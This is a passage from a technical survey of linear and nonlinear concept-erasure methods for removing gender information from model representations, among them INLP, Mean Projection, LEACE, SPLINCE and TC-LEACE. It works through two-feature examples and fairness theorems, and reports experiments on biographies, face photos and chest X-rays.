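2. Compute the projection onto the classifier's null space.
3. Apply it to all the vectors.
4. Return to step 1 with the projected vectors.

The procedure should stop when no linear classifier does better than always guessing the more common label. Ravfogel and colleagues instead fixed the number of rounds in advance, at 35 for word vectors and 300 for BERT's vectors of biographies. The procedure combines all the projections into one matrix. Each new classifier's weights are at right angles to all earlier ones, so a later round never brings back what an earlier one removed. Multiplying hundreds of matrices lets rounding errors build up, so the team's code recomputes the combined projection from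 all the classifiers' weights in every round.

A classifier for a binary attribute has a single weight vector, so each round removes one dimension. After 300 rounds, a 768-dimensional vector has at least 468 dimensions left. For an attribute with k values, a round can remove up to k dimensions.

An example adapted from *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows why one round of projection is often not enough. An encoder represents each biography as (s, s + g), where s is +1 if the biography has a lot of surgical vocabulary and −1 if it has little, and g is +1 for men and −1 for women. The four combinations are equally common. A linear classifier with weights (−1, 1) predicts gender perfectly, because it subtracts the first number from the second. Projecting out that direction moves all four vectors onto the diagonal, where both coordinates are equal. But the men's average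 is now (0.5, 0.5) and the women's is (−0.5, −0.5), so a new linear classifier can still do better than chance. A second round removes the diagonal too, which leaves every vector at (0, 0) and erases the information about surgical vocabulary along with gender.

Removing gender information from a whole dataset can still leave gender predictable within one occupation. Suppose a coordinate is +1 for male nurses and female surgeons and −1 for female nurses and male surgeons, with equal numbers in each group. It doesn't predict gender over the whole dataset, but it identifies gender perfectly among nurses. The TPR gap compares men and women within an occupation, so in their classification experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round's gender classifier only on examples from a single, randomly chosen class of the main task, such as nurses in one round and professors in the next.

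### A single projection along the difference of means

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, argue that INLP needs many rounds because its classifiers give it the wrong direction to project out. INLP mostly uses support vector machines, which place the boundary between two groups to leave the widest possible gap, so only the vectors near the boundary determine its position. If most of a group lies farther away, the two groups can remain easy to tell apart after the projection.

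Mean Projection, an alternative to INLP, takes the average vector of each group, μ₁ and μ₀, and removes each vector's component along the difference μ₁ − μ₀. Every vector in a group influences its mean, and the two means coincide after the projection. An attribute with two values needs one projection, and an attribute with n values needs n − 1. In tests on the same word vectors, INLP took 10 to 15 rounds to bring a linear classifier down to chance, while Mean Projection took one.

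In the example with surgical vocabulary, the average for men is (0, 1) and the average for women is (0, −1). Mean Projection sets the second coordinate to zero, leaving (s, 0), which removes all information about gender and keeps all information about s.

A few outliers can move a mean a long way, which makes Mean Projection unreliable. For example, if 99 men have the value 0 on some coordinate, one man has the value 100, and all 100 women have the value 1, both groups have a mean of 1. Mean Projection then has nothing to remove, but a cut-off at 0.5 sorts 199 of the 200 people correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose a second method that replaces the mean with the Tukey median, a central point that outliers barely affect. They prove that this method is close to the best possible single projection in the worst case, but it takes too much computation in hundreds of dimensions, so they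 recommend Mean Projection in practice.

### LEACE and the linear guardedness theorem

Belrose and colleagues proved that matching the group means is exactly what linear erasure requires. By their definition, representations X linearly guard an attribute Z if no linear classifier can predict Z from X with a lower average loss than the best constant guess. This has to hold for every loss that is convex in the classifier's output, a class that includes the usual training losses, such as logistic loss. They show that linear guardedness is equivalent to each of these conditions:

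- All groups have the same mean representation, E[X | Z = i] = E[X].
- Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with Z.
- Every linear score has the same average in all groups.

One half of the proof shows that if all groups have the same mean vector, no linear classifier can do better than the best classifier that gives everyone the same score. For a convex loss, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average score. A linear classifier's average score over a group is its score on the group's mean vector, so groups with the same mean vector have the same average score. Giving everyone that score therefore does at least as well as using the original classifier.

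The other half shows that equal means are necessary. Let p be the share of people with Z = 1, so that the best constant guess gives everyone a probability of p. Starting from that guess, the slope of the logistic loss with respect to the classifier's weights is

−Cov(X, Z) = −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

If the means differ, this slope is not zero, and moving the weights slightly in the direction of μ₁ − μ₀ brings the loss below that of the constant guess. The equation also shows why equal means and zero covariance are the same condition.

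The theorem concerns average loss, so it does not rule out the classifier in the outlier example, which was right 99.5% of the time. The group means in that example are equal, so training with logistic loss would give that coordinate no weight, but someone could still set the cut-off by hand. With that cut-off, 1% of the men and 100% of the women would pass even though their average scores are equal, so linear guardedness does not ensure demographic parity.

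For a matrix P to erase Z, it must satisfy PΣ_XZ = 0, where Σ_XZ contains the covariances between the coordinates of X and Z. With two groups, this means only that P must send the direction μ₁ − μ₀ to zero. Many matrices do so, including that of Mean Projection. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, as measured by the average squared distance between the old and new vectors:

r(x) = x − S⁻¹ Q S (x − E[X])

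Here S is Σ_XX^(−1/2), where Σ_XX is the covariance matrix of X, and Q is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of SΣ_XZ. If X does not vary in some direction, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse. The formula corresponds to four steps.

1. Subtract the overall mean and multiply by S. This is called whitening. It rescales the cloud of vectors so that it varies equally in every direction.
2. Apply Q, which keeps only the part of the vector that correlates with Z.
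3. Multiply by S⁻¹ to undo the whitening.
4. Subtract the result from the original vector.

For two groups the formula is simpler. With δ = μ₁ − μ₀,

r(x) = x − [δᵀ Σ_XX⁻¹ (x − E[X]) / δᵀ Σ_XX⁻¹ δ] δ

The fraction measures how much gender signal x contains, and LEACE subtracts that amount along δ. The fraction's weights, Σ_XX⁻¹δ, are proportional to those of the best least-squares classifier for gender. LEACE's projection is generally oblique because it measures along Σ_XX⁻¹δ but subtracts along δ. INLP uses a classifier's weights for both steps, and Mean Projection uses δ for both.

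In the example, the classifier's weights are proportional to (−1, 1), so the amount of signal is (s + g) − s = g. LEACE subtracts g from the second coordinate, leaving (s, s). The table shows what each method does to the four vectors.

| Original vector | Gender | INLP, one round | Mean Projection | LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 2) | man | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | woman | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
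| (−1, 0) | man | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | woman | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The average squared change is 2 for Mean Projection and 1 for LEACE. For INLP, it is 0.5 after the first round, when gender is still readable, and 3 after the second.

An oblique projection can change the vectors less on average than an orthogonal one. An orthogonal projection finds the nearest point in a given subspace, but erasure only requires that the projection map the direction δ to zero, not that the vectors end up in a particular subspace. LEACE can therefore replace the second coordinate with its best estimate from the first.

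Whether this is an advantage depends on what comes after the projection. If someone retrains a linear classifier on the new vectors, (s, 0) and (s, s) are equally useful, because each is a linear function of the other. If the rest of the network stays unchanged, the difference can be large, because a later layer that read s from the second coordinate would get 0 after Mean Projection and the right value after LEACE.

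LEACE also removes few dimensions, one for a binary attribute and at most k − 1 for an attribute with k values. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from BERT's vectors, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than chance.

### Where the projection goes

Ravfogel and colleagues project the encoder's output and retrain the final classifier, because the old one may have relied on directions that the projection removed. However, retraining can increase bias if the new classifier makes better use of the remaining gender signal. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the occupation classifier after LEACE, its RMS TPR gap rose from 0.084 to 0.158.

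A projection at a single point leaves the earlier layers as they were, and any later nonlinear layers may be able to recover the attribute. Belrose and colleagues therefore propose concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer:

1. Fit LEACE to the vectors that enter the first layer, and apply it.
2. Run the edited vectors through that layer.
3. Fit a new LEACE projection to the vectors that enter the next layer, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

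The order matters because an edit at one layer changes the vectors in all later layers, so projections fitted to the unedited model might not erase the attribute completely. Storing every text's vectors between layers took up to 500 GB in the experiments. Recomputing them avoids this storage, but the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of layers.

In this setting the rest of the network stays fixed, so small edits have large effects. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from Meta's LLaMA-7B and measured how well the model predicted text, using bits per byte, where lower is better. LEACE raised the score from 0.69 to 1.73, and a similar method that uses orthogonal projections raised it to 3.24. Deleting random directions instead left it at 0.69. INLP removes so many dimensions that using it at several layers turns a model's output into gibberish.

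Unlike orthogonal projections, oblique projections can make vectors longer. In the table, LEACE turns (1, 0) into (1, 1). Over many layers, this growth sometimes caused numerical overflow. Belrose and colleagues solved the problem by mixing the LEACE matrix with an orthogonal projection matrix wherever the total variance would otherwise increase. The mixture still erases the attribute because both matrices send the same directions to zero.

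For text generation, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, apply INLP each time the model chooses a word. GPT-2 turns the text so far, c, into a vector f(c) and compares it with a vector e(v) for every word v in its vocabulary. Their method, autoregressive INLP, inserts the projection into that comparison:

p̂(v | c) ∝ exp(e(v) · P f(c))

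The aim is to break some associations and keep others. After "The man performing surgery on a patient is a", the model should still expect "doctor" because of "surgery", but not because of "man". Full projection made the output fairest but also damaged the language most, so the method mixes the projected prediction with the original one, p:

α p̂(v | c) + (1 − α) p(v | c)

The weight α can be fixed or can change from word to word. If it changes, the method takes the most likely next words, keeps the sensitive ones, meaning those that lie far along the bias direction, and averages their bias scores, weighted by their probabilities. If two sensitive words have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and bias scores of 0.8 and 0.4, then α = (0.24 + 0.04) / 0.4 = 0.7. In the paper, α is meant to be large when many of the likely words are sensitive, but if only one is sensitive and its bias score is 0.8,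 the formula gives α = 0.8 even if that word's probability is only 1%.

### Limits of the linear guarantee

Linear guardedness does not protect against nonlinear classifiers. Suppose a coordinate is either +1 or −1 for men, equally often, and always 0 for women. Both means are zero, so LEACE does not change the coordinate, but its absolute value reveals everyone's gender. This also happens with real word vectors, where a small neural network still reached 85.0% accuracy after INLP had reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3%.

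The guarantee holds for a final classifier with a single linear layer, so it makes sense to apply the projection just before that classifier, as is usual. But the guarantee covers only that layer's scores. Belrose and colleagues point out that turning the scores for several classes into probabilities is nonlinear, so a second classifier that receives those probabilities may be able to recover the attribute.

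The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the projection. Ravfogel and colleagues assume a large training sample from the same distribution as the texts the model will later see, and they warn that this is hard to achieve in practice. In experiments with text generation, Liang and colleagues trained a bias classifier on simple template sentences, and it scored 91.4% on other templates but only 53.6% on varied real-world text. Projecting onto the null space of such a classifier would remove a direction that means little in ordinary writing. Adding real-world text and partial sentences to the training data raised the score on real-world text to only 63.7%.

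### Nonlinear erasers

Gradient-based projection, from Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, replaces INLP's linear classifier with a small neural network f. The network's output is zero on its decision boundary, where it considers both genders equally likely. The method moves each vector towards the nearest part of that boundary:

x′ = x − f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient, the direction in which the network's output rises fastest. For a linear classifier the gradient is w, and the formula becomes the hand calculation at the start of this section. For a neural network the gradient's direction differs from vector to vector, so the step does not remove one whole dimension from all the vectors. The method then trains a new network on the moved vectors and repeats. After Iskander and colleagues applied it to word vectors, a nonlinear classifier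 they had not used for the erasure still predicted gender with 69.9% accuracy, compared with 94.4% after INLP.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, go back to a single orthogonal projection but choose it by a stricter test. Instead of matching only the group means, they try to make the groups' entire distributions match. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar vectors are within each group with how similar they are across groups:

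MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

The vectors x and x′ come from one group and y and y′ from the other, and k is a similarity score that falls as two vectors move apart. With their choice of k, the measure is zero only if the two groups' distributions are identical. In the example where men are at ±1 and women at 0, the measure would be well above zero, and the projection would have to remove that coordinate.

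The method uses gradient descent to search for the projection that minimizes this measure. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer erases more of the attribute but also more of the other information. Because the search does not match the means exactly, Saillenfest and Lemberger also offer a version that first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE.

The newest of these methods gives up projection altogether. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train two networks together. An encoder e turns each representation x into an erased version z = e(x), and a decoder d tries to rebuild x from z and the person's gender c. Training minimises

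‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ · HSIC(z, c)

averaged over the data. The second term, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures the dependence between z and c and is zero only if there is none. Since the decoder receives the gender separately, z does not need to contain it, but z must contain everything else that the decoder needs. If the decoder also receives the opposite gender, it produces a swapped copy of the representation, much as counterfactual data augmentation produces a swapped copy of a text.

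On BERT's vectors of biographies, this method reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to about 56%, roughly chance, while occupations could still be predicted with about 74% accuracy. The strongest earlier nonlinear method removed gender information to the same level but left occupation accuracy at about 61%, even though it used the occupation labels and the new method did not.

Simai and colleagues prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and z is fully independent of gender, no classifier can recover gender from z, and z keeps all other information. Training on a finite dataset does not guarantee either condition. The proof also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of gender, which is not true of occupations in data where most surgeons are men. When useful information is related to gender, no method can keep all of it and remove every trace of gender. Simai and colleagues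 gradually increased this dependence in a simulation and found that small amounts did correspondingly little harm.

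## Mathematical analysis of when each method costs accuracy

When gender and occupation are related, removing gender from a representation also removes some information about occupation. In a model with only two features, we can compute exactly how much accuracy each method loses.

### A two-feature example

Suppose a classifier has to tell nurses from surgeons. The task label Y is +1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, and gender Z is +1 for women and −1 for men. Both occupations and both genders are equally common. Y and Z agree for 80% of people, so 80% of the nurses are women and 80% of the surgeons are men. Each biography has two features:

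- x₁ = Y + ε, where ε is noise with a standard normal distribution. This stands for the vocabulary of the job.
- x₂ = Z. This stands for the pronoun.

The classifier is linear, with weights chosen by least squares to minimise the average squared difference between its score and Y. A positive score means "nurse". The classifier is refitted after each treatment, and the test data always keep their original pronouns.

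Without debiasing, the classifier's weights are 0.390 on x₁ and 0.366 on x₂. It therefore labels a woman a nurse if her x₁ is above −0.94, and a man a nurse if his is above 0.94. It correctly classifies Φ(1.94) = 97.4% of female nurses and Φ(0.06) = 52.5% of male nurses, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the TPR gap is 0.45. It also correctly classifies 97.4% of male surgeons and 52.5% of female surgeons, so its accuracy is 0.8 · 97.4% + 0.2 · 52.5% = 88.4%.

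For every biography, CDA adds a copy with the sign of x₂ flipped and x₁ and Y unchanged. The pronoun is uncorrelated with the job in the doubled data, so its weight drops to zero. The classifier then recognises Φ(1) = 84.1% of nurses of either gender. This is a loss of 4.3 points, because the classifier now ignores the pronoun, which did help predict the job in the original data.

Projection can remove either of two differences between women and men. One is the overall difference, which Mean Projection and LEACE remove. The average woman is at (0.6, 1) and the average man at (−0.6, −1). The 0.6 comes entirely from the job, because 80% of women are nurses. Projecting out the direction (0.6, 1) leaves a single number for the classifier to use:

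x₁ − 0.6 x₂

This lowers every woman's job score by 0.6 and raises every man's by 0.6. The classifier now correctly classifies Φ(0.4) = 65.5% of female nurses and Φ(1.6) = 94.5% of male nurses. The gap has reversed, to −0.29, and accuracy is 71.3%, lower than the 80% that a classifier using only the pronoun would achieve.

The other option is to remove the difference between women and men who have the same job. Female nurses average (1, 1) and male nurses (1, −1), and for surgeons the averages are (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). In both cases the difference is (0, 2), which involves only the pronoun. Removing it leaves x₁, which gives the same classifier as CDA.

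The last two columns of the table add a proxy, x₃ = Z plus standard normal noise, which the swap list misses.

| Treatment | Accuracy | TPR gap | Accuracy with proxy | TPR gap with proxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.4% | 0.45 | 88.4% | 0.45 |
| CDA | 84.1% | 0 | 86.5% | 0.18 |
| Projecting out the overall difference | 71.3% | −0.29 | 71.3% | −0.29 |
| Projecting out the difference within each label | 84.1% | 0 | 84.1% | 0 |

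Without treatment, the proxy gets no weight because the pronoun already gives gender exactly. CDA makes the pronoun useless, so the weight on the proxy rises from zero to 0.165, compared with 0.451 on x₁. The classifier regains more than half of the accuracy it lost, but only because it is using gender again. High accuracy after CDA can therefore mean that the word list is incomplete.

Both projections automatically remove the gender information in the proxy, x₃, because they find their directions from gender labels and x₃ differs between women and men. Once the projection has removed the direction shared by the pronoun and the proxy, only their difference, x₃ − x₂, remains, and it is pure noise.

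The cost of removing the overall difference depends heavily on how closely gender and job are related. If they agree in a share a of cases and r = 2a − 1, the accuracy is

a Φ(1 − r) + (1 − a) Φ(1 + r)

With 60% agreement, projection lowers accuracy only from 84.6% to 82.7%, but it reverses the gap from 0.10 to −0.10 without shrinking it. With 90% agreement, accuracy falls from 91.1% to 61.8%.

In this example, choosing which difference to remove matters more than choosing between CDA and projection. But the example's assumptions favor both methods. Its swaps are perfect, while real ones can produce odd or false sentences. Its directions are known exactly, but in practice they have to be estimated from a limited number of texts. The difference between women and men is also the same for nurses and surgeons, and at right angles to the job vocabulary, which suits the within-label projection.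 The example has no encoder, so it cannot show how CDA changes a deep network, or whether a nonlinear classifier could recover gender after a projection.

The losses on real biographies are much smaller than 17 points. In *LEACE*, accuracy with all 28 occupations fell from 79.3% to 77.3% after erasure, and refitting the classifier raised it to 78.1%.

### Why overall erasure conflicts with the task

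The reversal in the example is a case of a general result. In November 2026, He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that erasing an attribute from a whole population conflicts with keeping the task whenever the two are related. They start from the law of total covariance, which splits the covariance between the representation X and the attribute Z into two parts:

Cov(X, Z) = E[Cov(X, Z | Y)] + Cov(E[X | Y], E[Z | Y])

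The first part is the average association between the representation and gender among people with the same job. The second part exists only because different jobs have different average vectors and different shares of women. In the two-feature example, the split is

(0.6, 1) = (0, 0.64) + (0.6, 0.36)

The first part lies along the pronoun direction. The second is 0.6 times (1, 0.6), the direction from the average surgeon to the average nurse. With two task labels, the second part always lies along the line between the two label averages, and it grows with the distance between those averages and with the difference in the share of women between the two labels.

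Linear erasure makes the left side zero, so the two parts must then cancel. If both parts are zero, nurses and surgeons have the same average vector, and a linear classifier can no longer learn to tell them apart. If they are not zero, a linear classifier can still predict gender among people with the same job. The example is the second case. After the overall projection, female nurses average 0.4 and male nurses 1.6, so a cut-off at 1 correctly sorts 73% of the nurses by gender.

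He and colleagues put this as a proposition about scores. Let β be the difference between the share of women and the share of men who have the positive label:

β = P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Y = 1 | Z = −1)

In the example β is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If β is not zero and the representation is linearly guarded, no linear score can have both of these properties:

- Its average differs between nurses and surgeons.
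- Within each job, its average is the same for women and men.

To prove this, suppose a score has the second property, with an average of g₁ for nurses and g₀ for surgeons. The overall average for each gender is then g₀ plus that gender's share of nurses times (g₁ − g₀), so the averages for women and men differ by β(g₁ − g₀). Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero, so g₁ must equal g₀, and the score does not distinguish nurses from surgeons on average.

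A nonlinear eraser does not avoid the problem. If a representation is independent of gender but still carries information about the job, the same reasoning shows that gender must be partly predictable from the representation once the job is known. He et al. point out that this is the familiar conflict in fair classification between demographic parity and equalised odds. Equalised odds is stricter than equal opportunity because it requires both true and false positive rates to match across groups.

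Gender can also remain readable within occupations when β is zero. LEACE removes a single direction for a binary attribute. If women and men differ in one direction among nurses and in another among surgeons, removing one direction cannot hide both differences. One way around this is to train INLP's gender classifiers within one occupation at a time, as Ravfogel and colleagues did.

### Predicting the cost

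He and colleagues also derived a formula for how much accuracy a linear classifier will lose. They measure accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a score separates nurses from surgeons by the same distance d among women as among men. Guardedness then requires lowering the women's scores by βd relative to the men's. In the example, d is 2, so the relative shift is 1.2, with each woman's score falling by 0.6 and each man's rising by 0.6.

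The shift does not affect comparisons between two people of the same gender. It affects comparisons between a woman and a man. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread σ in every group, and Δ = d/σ, the probabilities of a correct ranking are

- Φ(Δ/√2) for a nurse and a surgeon of the same gender,
- Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2) for a female nurse and a male surgeon,
- Φ((1 + β)Δ/√2) for a male nurse and a female surgeon.

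With β = 0.6 and Δ = 2, these are 0.92, 0.71 and 0.99. The gain in the third group does little to offset the loss in the second, because 64% of nurse–surgeon pairs are in the second group (a female nurse and a male surgeon) and only 4% are in the third (the reverse). Pairs that follow the stereotype are always more common than pairs that reverse it. The overall AUROC falls from 0.95 without treatment to 0.79.

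A team can estimate the loss before erasing anything, because the formula uses only how often the labels occur together and how well the classifier ranks people of the same gender. The estimate assumes that erasure leaves the same-gender rankings intact, which real erasers do only approximately.

### SPLINCE and task-conditional LEACE

One response is to keep the overall target but protect the task as far as possible. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, do this with SPLINCE, which an early version of the paper called SPLICE. LEACE chooses the smallest edit that erases the attribute, without regard to what the representation is for. SPLINCE adds a second condition:

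P Σ_XY = Σ_XY

Here Σ_XY contains the covariances between the representation and the task label. This keeps all of those covariances unchanged. Among the matrices that meet both conditions, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the vectors least. No such matrix exists if the directions to erase overlap with those to keep. Fitting SPLINCE requires labels for both the attribute and the task, whereas fitting LEACE requires only attribute labels.

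The second condition often makes no difference. Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections remove the same directions, a linear classifier refitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after either projection. This is because an invertible linear map connects the two sets of projected vectors, so the new weights can compensate for any difference. In the two-feature example, Mean Projection, LEACE and SPLINCE all remove the direction (0.6, 1), and all three reach 71.3% accuracy after refitting.

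SPLINCE can help when the refit has a penalty. Holstege and colleagues tested this on telling professors from other people in Bias in Bios. They fine-tuned BERT on samples in which being a professor coincided with being male in 50% to 90% of cases, and tested it on biographies without that association. As the association grew stronger, SPLINCE gave higher accuracy than LEACE and Mean Projection, both overall and for the combination of gender and job that had the lowest accuracy. At 90%, LEACE kept only 7% of the covariance with the task label, measured by squared length, and Mean Projection kept 0.1%. But SPLINCE's accuracy advantage shrank to zero as the penalty weakened, as the theorem predicts.

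It also disappeared on the full dataset with 28 occupations, where gender and job are less closely related. After refitting, accuracy was 81.6% with both LEACE and SPLINCE, and the TPR gaps were 13.1 and 13.3 points respectively, compared with 14.2 without erasure. The extra labels therefore seem to help ordinary occupation classifiers very little.

The case for SPLINCE is stronger in language models, where the last layer usually stays fixed. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models unfinished sentences such as "the plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had two scores, one for how strongly stereotypes link it to men and one for whether the word itself is male ("waiter" rather than "waitress"). The aim was to remove the influence of the stereotype while keeping that of the word's actual gender. The table shows how much a one-point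 increase in each score multiplied the odds of "he", where 1 means no effect.

| Model and treatment | Stereotype score | Factual score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B, original | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B, LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 7B, SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B, LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B, SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed the effect of stereotypes, but SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect. In Llama 2 7B, however, SPLINCE strengthened the factual effect, so preserving a covariance does not necessarily preserve the model's behaviour. On a second task, identifying which profession a pronoun refers to, SPLINCE did better than the other projections in two of three Llama models, but its accuracy fell when it edited several layers at once.

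He and colleagues instead change what is removed. Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) removes only the differences between groups within each task label. It uses the LEACE formula with a different projection Q. In LEACE, Q projects onto the whitened covariance between the representation and gender, while in TC-LEACE it projects onto two whitened covariances, one computed among nurses and one among surgeons. TC-LEACE therefore removes up to two directions.

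To fit TC-LEACE, a team needs examples labeled with both gender and job, including enough women and men in each job. The team can then apply it to new texts without either label.

TC-LEACE is designed to leave gender predictable to the extent that a person's job reveals it. In the two-feature example, x₁ alone still predicts gender correctly 70% of the time after the within-label projection, because most nurses are women. This is unacceptable if the goal is to remove every trace of gender from the representation, but it is not a drawback if the goal is an accurate occupation classifier with equal error rates. Accuracy can still fall if the directions that separate women from men within a job also help to separate the jobs.

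He et al. studied only tasks with two labels. With 28 occupations, the same construction would remove up to 28 directions, and the estimates for occupations with few women or few men would be poor.

### Tests on faces and chest X-rays

The experiments by He and colleagues used image representations. The mathematics applies to any vectors, but the losses may differ in size for text.

The first set came from CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as smiling or wearing earrings. Each test used one attribute as the task and another as the attribute to erase. The tests covered 85 such pairs, with |β| from 0 to 0.684, and four image encoders, including OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv2.

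Across the 85 pairs, the average loss from comparisons between groups was 0.011 to 0.014 AUROC for a linear classifier, depending on the encoder. Among the third of pairs with the strongest association, it was 0.031 to 0.039. Predictions of this loss made before erasure were off by about 0.003 on average and accounted for 92% to 96% of the variation between pairs.

After LEACE, a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 at detecting the erased attribute in the data used for the erasure, as the theorem guarantees. But a small neural network that was also given the task label scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on new faces. By this measure, LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the attribute information that had been readable among examples with the same task label. Most of that information is nonlinear, which LEACE is not designed to remove, so it is weak evidence for the proposition. Linear classifiers given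 the task label provide better evidence, scoring 0.579 on average with CLIP and 0.619 for the most strongly associated pairs.

TC-LEACE cut the loss from comparisons between groups by about two thirds where the association was strong. It did slightly worse than LEACE where the association was weak, probably because it removes two directions instead of one. The improvement over all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

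The second set of experiments is closer to a real use. A hospital might share representations of chest X-rays so that others can train software to detect a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The images can also show a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has had treatment. In 19,237 X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand, 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without one, so β was about 0.77. The table gives AUROC on new patients for RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays.

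| Measure | Untreated | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Detecting a tube when the diagnosis is known, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting a tube when the diagnosis is known, best classifier | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE lowered the linear classifier's performance by 0.176. TC-LEACE reduced that loss by 76% while leaving about as much information about the tube within each diagnosis as LEACE did. Comparisons between images with and without a tube accounted for 0.128 of the LEACE loss. The formula had predicted 0.146, which was too high because erasure was only approximate on new patients.

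LEACE also reversed the pattern of errors, much as the overall projection did for female nurses. Before erasure, the classifier separated pneumothorax images from normal ones better when the pneumothorax image showed a tube (0.949) than when it didn't (0.886). After erasure, it did much worse on pneumothorax images with a tube (0.614) than on those without one (0.808), because a tube now lowered the classifier's score for pneumothorax instead of raising it.

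The neural network lost only 0.021, so LEACE had mostly hidden the information from linear classifiers without destroying it. Debiasing usually puts a linear classifier directly after the projection, and that classifier suffers the full loss in accuracy. A network with more layers can recover the task information, but it can also recover the protected attribute.

TC-LEACE was slightly worse than LEACE at preventing linear classifiers from detecting the tube, probably because it had too little data. Only about 100 of the images used to fit it showed a tube without a pneumothorax, which is few for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions. When He and colleagues fitted and tested each method on the same images, linear classifiers given the diagnosis scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two groups after LEACE, but only 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. This result is also the clearest confirmation of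 the proposition, because LEACE left a linear signal within diagnoses even where its guarantee held.

Two further encoders gave similar results. For refitted linear classifiers, SPLINCE was never more than 0.009 away from LEACE, in line with the theorem of Holstege and colleagues. Another published method, which uses each patient's known tube status to subtract the average difference between the groups, made the tube easier to detect. It raised a neural network's score at detecting the tube within diagnoses from 0.877 to 0.944. Subtracting a fixed vector from every image with a tube also removes the part of the difference that comes from the diagnosis, which makes those images distinguishable from images without a tube that have the same diagnosis.

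### The fairness criterion behind each method

Among the projection methods, Mean Projection, LEACE and SPLINCE give women and men the same average on every linear score, which is a linear version of demographic parity. TC-LEACE and the within-occupation form of INLP aim for equal averages among people with the same label, which is a linear version of equalised odds. Equal averages don't guarantee equal prediction rates, but the within-label projection did equalise the rates in the two-feature example because the scores were normally distributed with the same spread in every group.

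CDA aims at something else. Veitch, D’Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a classifier f counterfactually invariant to an attribute if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′. Here X(z) is the text as it would have been if the attribute had been z and everything the attribute does not influence had stayed the same. Training on swapped copies is a direct way to enforce this, and its success depends on how well the copies match the true counterfactuals. In the proxy example, the swap changes x₂ and leaves x₃ alone, so the copy is a text that no person of the other gender would typically have written.

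Veitch and colleagues show that an invariant classifier also satisfies one of the group criteria, depending on the causal structure. If the label causes the text, as when a person's job determines what goes into a biography, invariance implies equalised odds. This is why CDA and the within-label projection gave the same classifier in the first version of the example. In other causal structures, invariance implies demographic parity. The implication goes only one way, so equal error rates do not prove that a classifier is invariant.

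*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) extends this to three ways a misleading association can get into data. It assumes that the attribute does not itself affect the true label.

- If the recorded labels are wrong more often for one group, invariance corresponds to demographic parity. Their example is crime data in which race affects who gets prosecuted but not who commits crimes.
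- If people enter the dataset depending on their label and their group, it corresponds to equalised odds.
- If people enter it depending on their other features and their group, it corresponds to calibration, which means that a positive prediction is equally likely to be right for each group.

Overall projection does best in the first case. If the features that matter for the true label do not depend on group, they have the same average in both groups, so removing the overall difference leaves them unchanged. The conflict that He and colleagues describe arises when the relevant features differ on average between groups, as nursing vocabulary does between women and men.

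| Method | Criterion it aims at | What it needs besides a trained encoder or training texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CDA | Same prediction after a swap of the listed words | A list of word pairs |
| Mean Projection, LEACE | Demographic parity of average linear scores | Attribute labels |
| SPLINCE | Demographic parity of average linear scores, with task covariance preserved | Attribute and task labels |
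| INLP within occupations, TC-LEACE | Equalised odds of average linear scores | Attribute and task labels |

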